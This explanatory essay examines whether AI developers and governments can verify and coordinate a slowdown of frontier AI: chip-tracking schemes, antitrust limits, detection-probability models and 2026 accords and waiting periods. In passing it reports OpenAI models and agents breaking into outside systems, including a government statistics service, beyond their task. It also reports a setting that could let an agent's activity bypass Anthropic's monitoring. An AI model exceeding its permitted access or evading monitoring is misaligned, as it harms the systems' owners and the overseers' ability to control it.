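Private evidence can count against the company that holds it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

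### Missiles, uranium and chips

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two factors that affect how likely states are to agree to limit a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. The deeper it goes, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Agreements are least likely when military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widely used, because inspections would then have to be both intrusive and widespread.

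Long-range missiles do well on both counts because they look like little else except space rockets, and few businesses have any use for them. Uranium is a harder case because the same centrifuges can enrich it for a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors can tell the two apart by testing a sample, since reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% of the isotope that bombs need, while weapons material contains about 90%. Relatively few sites handle uranium, which also helps.

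AI does badly on both. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them could find the same flaws for a thief. In a race between developers, the activity that matters most is building a more capable model, and developers do that with the same kind of chips they use to answer customers' questions. Those chips are also widely spread. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. An inspector in a shared data centre might be working next to the confidential data of hundreds of other companies.

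Limits on only the largest training runs would be easier to verify, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and a site that draws 100 megawatts is difficult to hide. Most verification proposals therefore call for tracking chips and then checking what their owners do with them, somewhat as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Yonadav Shavit set out a scheme of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a chip is training a model, it holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every so often, the chip would record a short digital fingerprint of the weights, from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a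 random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. They could also repeat a few short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine.

Inspectors can have a good chance of finding a chip used in a forbidden run even if they check only a small random sample. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the developer secretly uses 5,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors choose 60 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 5,000 is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

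Shavit's scheme also needs a register of who owns the chips, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about. A small percentage error in the register can hide a lot of chips, as it can with plutonium in the IAEA's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the register lost track of 1% of them, that would be 130,000, which is more than the whole of Horinger but less than a tenth of what OpenAI had at the time. A register with gaps of that size might therefore be good enough to stop a developer from secretly matching the leaders, but not to stop a smaller project.

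Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how inspections had worked under three kinds of nuclear agreement. He thought that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would also need to start with an incomplete system that they could expand quickly when they wanted to. The history of nuclear testing supports the second point, since years of arguing about seismometers left experts much better prepared when governments finally wanted a test ban.

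In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways of checking compliance, so that one might still catch a cheat who defeated another. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Whistleblowers need no new hardware and could reveal things a chip cannot record, such as a decision to mislead the inspectors.

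Even a complete monitoring system would miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Suppose a treaty caps the computing used in any training run, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would originally have needed eight times the cap. The cap would also do little to stop researchers from finding those methods. Barnett estimated how much computing 36 algorithmic innovations had each taken to develop, and found that about half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. The computing needed for the more demanding innovations has been doubling every year, so a cap might slow them more in future.

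Most of these schemes also concentrate on training, whereas a growing share of AI research consists of running existing models. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so inspectors who had followed every training run at the company would have seen its computing grow much as before while its models improved about twice as fast. They might have noticed AI agents using more of the chips, but only if they could tell agents doing research for Anthropic from those working for customers.

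## What have AI companies and governments agreed, and has it slowed anything?

By early December 2026, leading AI companies had agreed to warn one another about certain dangers and to let outsiders check their safety controls. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to tell each other about serious AI accidents. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The clearest slowdown came when Anthropic voluntarily delayed training a new generation of models by at least six weeks.

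### Sharing warnings and test results

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities. INPO can use its ratings to put financial pressure on a careless nuclear plant, but the Forum has no comparable way to make a reluctant member share information.

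A company that hears about a new way to trick models into explaining how to make a weapon can block it before anyone tries it on the company's own model. But the agreement covers dangers and does not require members to say what they are training or when they will release it, so it can make the race safer without slowing it down.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than it had expected. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company learned about faults its own tests might have missed. But every model they tested was already on the market, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the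 results came out. The companies revealed almost nothing about work in progress, which probably made the exchange easier to agree on.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for risks such as cyberattacks before their developers release them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with its predecessor in 2024. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing in May 2026. In principle, the centre could tell each company whether its rivals' models had passed the same tests.

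The public knows little about how the US government reviews frontier models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that relied on a voluntary framework for these reviews. In September a coalition of advocates was still asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until a government publishes such terms, outsiders cannot tell what happens when a model fails a review.

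### A hotline for AI incidents

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to start a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some analysts thought these small steps were important because working groups can keep a problem from escalating.

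A channel like this could matter a great deal in an emergency. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick explanation through the channel could calm them if they believed it.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident, or how a government should respond to an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

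Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, much as weapons laboratories once discussed fences and accounting systems.

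The hotline between Washington and Moscow had a similar purpose, and the arms race continued after it opened. An AI alert also has a drawback that Kennedy's messages did not, because a government that reports a model escaping from its developer reveals that the developer has a model capable of escaping. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a rival may respond to such news by speeding up, so a government might delay sending the alert.

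### Promises of good practice

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor should check the controls again, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

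Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and a company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

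The accord's effect is hard to separate from other pressures. Anthropic had already promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November, after signing the accord, but two other things could also explain its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed Amodei's plan, which began with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI was under pressure because its models had broken into outside systems.

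Amodei thinks good practices spread mainly because companies compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Losing recruits penalizes a careless company, much like the fine in the example of the two firms.

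This pressure works even when nobody can inspect a company, but it rewards only practices that recruits can see and care about. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, raises two further problems in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A recruit may name a practice just to please Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what candidates want. More seriously, Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and by staying there it speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei acknowledges this tension and thinks a company that isn't leading can still influence others, but less strongly.

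Six countries and ten companies signed another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Anyone could see when a country broke the norm against atmospheric nuclear tests, whereas a company accused of breaking the Paris Call's testing promise could reply that a test had not been appropriate.

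The United States and China have a firmer understanding about military uses. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This covers much more than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's command systems, and the understanding doesn't require either to develop AI more slowly.

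The main arrangements rely heavily on reputation.

| Arrangement | What the parties promised | Who checks | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | To share flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members themselves | Other members' trust |
| US government testing | To give officials early access to models | The Commerce Department's testing centre | The government's goodwill |
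| US-China incident channel | To report serious incidents | Each government, with its own intelligence | A diplomatic dispute |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors and directors of each company | Bad publicity and Trump's displeasure |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Outside testers, where a company uses them | Bad publicity |

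### Plans to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic called for AI companies to be able to pause together and verify that the others had done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that this would require a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of going too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause. None of these existed. Anthropic said it would discuss the problem with governments, researchers and other companies over the following months.

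The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They neither promised to slow down nor named a condition under which their companies should.

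John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This could make a difference in an assurance game, because a researcher at OpenAI who learns that senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta also want the option to slow down has more reason to expect them to cooperate. It would change little in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

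Amodei proposed a more definite, three-step plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

1. Companies let embedded evaluators check whether they keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
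3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The steps can overlap, so the plan is less rigid than the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. Anthropic also took the first step without waiting for others, much as Charles Osgood had advised states to do.

Within nine hours of the essay's publication, three of Amodei's main rivals had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. But a chief executive can endorse pacing without giving anything up as long as nobody has specified how slow the pace should be.

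On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks and accept testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a shorter wait immediately. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

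### How much does a waiting period slow anyone?

A 14-day wait costs a company less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes *v* times as fast with the old model as with no AI, and *w* times as fast with the new one. A wait of *T* days then costs

*T* × (1 − *v*/*w*)

days of progress. If *v* is 2 and *w* is 2.4, the 14-day wait costs about two and a third days, and a 90-day wait costs 15. If the new model would double the speed of research again, so that *w* is 4, the costs rise to 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when it most needs careful testing.

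In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the statistician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's trial hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50, but after reading the second essay he revised that figure to 85.

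Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals assume that each wait delays development by its full length. If each delays it by only half that, the longer waits would add six to nine months and the shorter ones six weeks.

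A wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. METR had ten business days, or 14 calendar days, to test Claude Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic's trial leaves room for roughly one such evaluation. Whether this helps depends on what the company does if evaluators find a problem late in the wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to check whether the company keeps to the 14 days, since its internal tools should show which model researchers are using. No law punishes a company for ending a voluntary wait early. But Anthropic became a listed company in November, so shareholders might sue if it misled them about its plans.

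### What has actually changed

The best evidence of a slowdown is a change to Anthropic's training schedule. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic said it would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

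The delay meets part of the test for whether a mechanism reduced competition, because the company had an earlier plan and abandoned it. Amodei said no security incident had forced the change, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month gap.

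Still, the original date comes from Anthropic's own account, and companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons such as late chips. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models in the meantime through later stages of training. But its staffing changes make the safety explanation more believable. Dozens of people who had been making its models more capable now worked on safety and security, and more than 100 others were joining them, including several senior leaders of the capability work. Anthropic would have had little reason to move these people if it were only waiting for chips.

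Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. This has delayed some launches. The pause protects the public from misuse but does less to slow the race, because the company can still use an unreleased model for its own research once any waiting period ends. Rivals who see only released models may wrongly think Anthropic has stopped developing new ones.

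No rival had promised Anthropic anything in return for the delay, so it did not result from an agreement. The endorsements in September may have made the delay seem less risky, or Amodei may have wanted to answer critics who doubted that he meant what he wrote.

Its competitors did little to reassure it. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself. On the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI presented AI products that could act more independently, including a personal assistant. Altman did postpone OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement did not mean it would have less to spend on training.

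Anthropic may have lost less by delaying its next AI model than the theory of racing predicts. Its shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors generally rewarded delays, companies would have less reason to cut corners. But one day's share price is weak evidence that they do, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks. Investors may also have been reacting to Amodei's call for a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

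### The case against pacing

Sacks suspects that the companies want such a law. He calls this regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest members. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their motives. Others had made a similar complaint in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic's call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

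Anthropic has since met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its own training. Some of its proposals are also the opposite of what a company trying to protect itself would normally ask for. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want companies to escape lawsuits just because they followed the rules.

The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they could help the biggest developers keep newcomers out. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models hurts the leader most and gives the others time to catch up. Anthropic would gain if the law imposed on its rivals the burdens it already accepts. But a rule solves a prisoner's dilemma by placing the burden on everyone, so a company's gain does not show whether the rule is good.

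In June 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies should make the technology safe by developing it in the open. Openness lets more people find faults, but it also helps weaker competitors catch up, and nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Huang had an obvious interest in rapid development because Nvidia sells the chips, but he still signed the White House Accord.

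Companies might also police themselves well enough without a law. INPO's record partly supports this, but a regulator backed INPO, and its members seldom competed for customers as AI companies do. Basu recounts that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A board committee and an independent auditor might have given those warnings more weight, but only if they could overrule the executives.

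The most common objection is that China would catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a full pause and accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If that lead is nine months, a single six-week delay by every American company would use up about a sixth of it. Six 90-day waits could use it up twice over if each delayed development by the full 90 days. His plan therefore depends on the size of the lead, which outsiders can only estimate, and he wants to protect it by restricting chip exports to China.

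Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Huawei's site in Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre, which supports the claim that the United States is far ahead in computing power. It is weaker evidence of how long China would need to match a particular model, since better methods can partly make up for fewer chips.

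China's government has also sounded more willing to cooperate than this objection suggests. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's speech did not commit China to anything, and the country that is behind gains the most when the leading country slows down. American officials could easily test his sincerity by asking for a small step they could verify.

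OpenAI said in June that governments must decide the pace of AI development. That would be more democratic than letting a few executives choose how quickly a technology changes everyone's lives. The position is also convenient for a company that would prefer not to slow down first, particularly while the American president opposes limits on that pace. But companies that want to slow down together do need a government's help, because the law may otherwise forbid it.

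### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Antitrust law limits what American companies can agree to, a constraint Kennedy and Khrushchev did not face when they agreed to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison an executive for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

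If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models before June, customers would have to use weaker models for longer and might pay more for them, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. The companies could argue that the delay made everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for an exception.

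This strictness makes sense because competitors who agree on how fast to develop a technology may also slow down work on its safety features. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting the allegation.

Exchanging information can also be illegal if it helps competitors coordinate prices or output. To trust one another to keep to an agreed pace, companies would need to know when each planned to start its next large training run, how much computing it would use and when it expected to release the result. Antitrust lawyers tell companies to keep such plans from competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information about security flaws is much safer legally because it reveals little about future products.

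The law can also allow common safety standards. A court would usually weigh the benefits of a shared test against any harm to competition, even if failing it delayed some models. A company may also slow down alone, as Anthropic did, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. Osgood's method of taking one-sided steps therefore suits companies better than a negotiated pact does. They still have to be careful about inviting competitors to follow. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors.

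Several exceptions exist, though few fit a slowdown well.

- Companies may lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis can therefore ask Congress for a speed limit that they could not safely agree on among themselves.
- A law on joint research reduces the legal risks of working together, but it does not protect most agreements that restrict what members research on their own.
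- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Its answer does not stop customers from suing.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the government to sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence in court. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

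If a president wanted a pact between AI developers, it would probably fit best under the last of these. Government officials would also attend the companies' meetings, which would make it harder for the companies to use safety as a cover for raising prices.

Antitrust law remained a problem in 2026. In his September essay, Amodei described some of the coordination that would help most with pacing as "legally challenging" and said it would need the government's support. The White House Accord two weeks later called on the companies to meet regularly, but a voluntary accord cannot change the Sherman Act, and the president's signature does not prevent a state or a customer from suing. The companies can discuss tests and precautions at those meetings fairly safely, but they would take a much greater legal risk by discussing when to start their next training runs.

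## Which mechanisms can work when progress is hidden?

Suppose the law let AI developers agree on a slower pace. Each would still have to decide whether to keep its word while its rivals could see little of what it was doing. Let *G* be what a developer gains, compared with keeping the agreement, from a secret breach that nobody detects. Let *L* be what it loses if somebody does detect the breach, and *p* the probability of that happening. On average a breach is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so keeping the agreement pays when

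*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

In an invented example, a developer gains 3 from a breach if nobody notices and loses 7 if somebody does. The chance of detection, *p*, then has to be above 0.30 to deter a breach, so inspectors could miss two breaches in three. If an unnoticed breach would instead win a lasting lead worth 27, with the same loss of 7 if noticed, *p* has to be above about 0.79. Inspection therefore has to be much more reliable for an agreement on whatever decides the race than for one on something minor, which can work even if inspectors miss most breaches.

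The condition assumes that the developer chooses once, knows the odds and cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that somebody responds to a breach in time to impose the loss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what should happen after inspectors find a breach. If nobody responds, *L* is zero, and no probability of detection is high enough to satisfy the condition.

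Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat will also choose the kind of breach inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden training runs in registered data centres but only 30% of those in secret ones, *p* is about 0.30, because a cheat would use a secret one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes into account that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

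Detectors can also raise false alarms. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, nobody is cheating, and any alarm ends the agreement, the agreement will last 20 months on average and has a 46% chance of collapsing within a year. More sensitive detectors raise *p* but usually cause more false alarms. Having an alarm trigger an inspection instead is safer. If inspectors clear up nine out of ten false alarms, the agreement's average life rises to 200 months, although a real cheat gains whatever time the inspection takes.

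### Less time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same logic to two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the rival does and the race restarts. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. Gan chose these payoffs to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

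At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that either country would pay for in Gan's example. The two countries would buy enough monitoring to deter a rival that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but too little to protect themselves from one that doesn't.

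A pause also gets harder to police as it goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to overtake the paused leader at the start, but less than six after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time at first but too late a year into the pause. Faster detection costs more, and the countries stop finding it worthwhile after about 19 months. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, that would happen after 11 months.

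Closely matched rivals have even less time. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the two can't start an agreement. This is discouraging for American AI companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart.

The deadline depends on the assumption that a country gains from overtaking a paused leader, even temporarily. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first once the pause ends. If only reaching that level first matters, the country that is behind has much less reason to cheat. However, Gan leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder.

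The threat to resume racing must also be believable, and greater danger can make it less so, even though it makes a pause more attractive. Gan tested the model with the risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Under those risks, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach during the first six months, so the threat would not deter cheating in that period.

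The design of an agreement affects how quickly a rival can respond to cheating. Suppose chips enforce the limits automatically and one country has secretly learned to unlock its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that the other country may need longer to unlock its chips, which gives the cheat more time to build a lead.

### What each mechanism needs

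A shared norm is easiest to maintain when others can see violations and a developer can't get most of the same benefit in private. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model without publishing safety tests. But a company can get much of the benefit of a model by using it for its own research without releasing it, so a norm about release restrains companies less as internal use becomes more valuable.

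Norms have sometimes held where outsiders could see very little. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, while they worked out safety rules. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) attributes their success partly to a small community that agreed on the risks. The biologists also understood that the pause was temporary, so each had little to gain by breaking it.

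A later norm against creating gene-edited babies failed even though some researchers knew about the project before the births. They didn't stop it, so better visibility would not have helped unless somebody had been willing to act. AI developers have far more money at stake than the biologists of the 1970s did, and Vermeer notes that many people who signed a 2023 call for an AI pause ignored it themselves.

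Sharing safety information depends least on seeing what a rival is doing. A company that hears about a new way around its safeguards can test it on its own model without trusting the sender. The sender doesn't need to check how the recipient uses the warning, as long as the sender benefits from having a safer rival and the warning doesn't help that rival catch up. Reports of security flaws usually meet both conditions, but training methods often don't, because many also make a model a better product.

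In joint staging, each stage must end with something both sides can check, such as opening a data centre to inspectors, rather than a promise to stop research. Each stage should also be short enough that cheating within it gains little. Suppose a breach would be worth 27 over a whole agreement, but the agreement is split into nine stages and a breach in any one is worth only 3. If a developer caught cheating still loses 7, inspectors need only a 30% chance of catching a breach in each stage to remove the expected gain from cheating. A developer that cheated in all nine stages would have a 4% chance of never being caught, if the chance of detection in each stage were independent of the others.

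Repeated inspections probably wouldn't be independent, because a project hidden well enough to pass one is likely to pass the next for the same reason. A secret lead also carries over from one stage to another. Inspectors would therefore have to vary their methods, and the checks would have to get faster as computing power grew.

### A verdict that does not say who is ahead

A mediating body could tell each developer whether the others were keeping an agreement without telling it how advanced they were. This could build trust without revealing that two rivals are nearly level. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing this is dangerous in highly decisive races.

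Parts of this arrangement already exist. In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which studied the risks from AI agents inside the companies. The companies had made no pact for METR to check, but it collected private information from all four rivals and could publish its report without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether companies keep promises about pacing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes, as one option, a review of a developer's code that reports only whether the work complies.

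Even a pass-or-fail result with no further detail reveals something about a company's capability. Suppose a company fails a check only if its model has a dangerous capability, and that in any quarter an advanced company fails 20% of the time and a less advanced one 5% of the time. A rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is advanced. One failure raises that to 80%. One pass lowers it only to 46%, but eight passes in a row lower it to 20%.

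The evaluator can reduce this leak by judging conduct, such as whether a company follows its own testing rules, because advanced and less advanced companies may break those equally often. It can also report on fixed dates instead of as events happen. If it announced that Anthropic had just completed its 14-day wait, rivals would learn that Anthropic had recently trained a model that advanced the frontier. An evaluator could also announce that a company had broken the agreement without naming it, but if only two companies had signed, each would know which one was responsible.

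A verdict with too little detail can mislead. Brinsa recounts that METR thought Anthropic would have been more informative in August if it had described its speed-up from AI as "roughly two" instead of less than two. A simple pass can also hide that a company is about to cross a threshold. METR disclosed in its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers could not have guessed from the conclusion alone.

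Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, because merely stating that a review took place can give false reassurance. But this conflicts with keeping rivals from learning who is ahead. One compromise would be to tell rivals only the evaluator's verdict and share the evidence with a government, so that somebody other than the evaluator could check the reasoning.

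The company being inspected has to trust the evaluator to keep its secrets, and the company's rivals have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence. If an evaluator detects 80% of breaches, reports 90% of those and convinces the rivals 90% of the time, the effective value of *p* is about 0.65. That would deter the small breach in the first example but not the one that wins a lasting lead.

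Evaluators are more likely to detect problems when they have close access to a company. During three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, a METR evaluator found that changing a single setting could let an AI agent's activity bypass the company's monitoring. But Charnock and colleagues note that many events that should prompt a review are visible only inside the company, so an evaluator who is there only part of the time relies on the company to report them, though unannounced visits would help.

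Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators protect their independence by declaring conflicts of interest, refusing payment that depends on the result, and waiting before they join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. The waiting period would be especially important for a shared evaluator, whose staff would know the secrets of several rivals.

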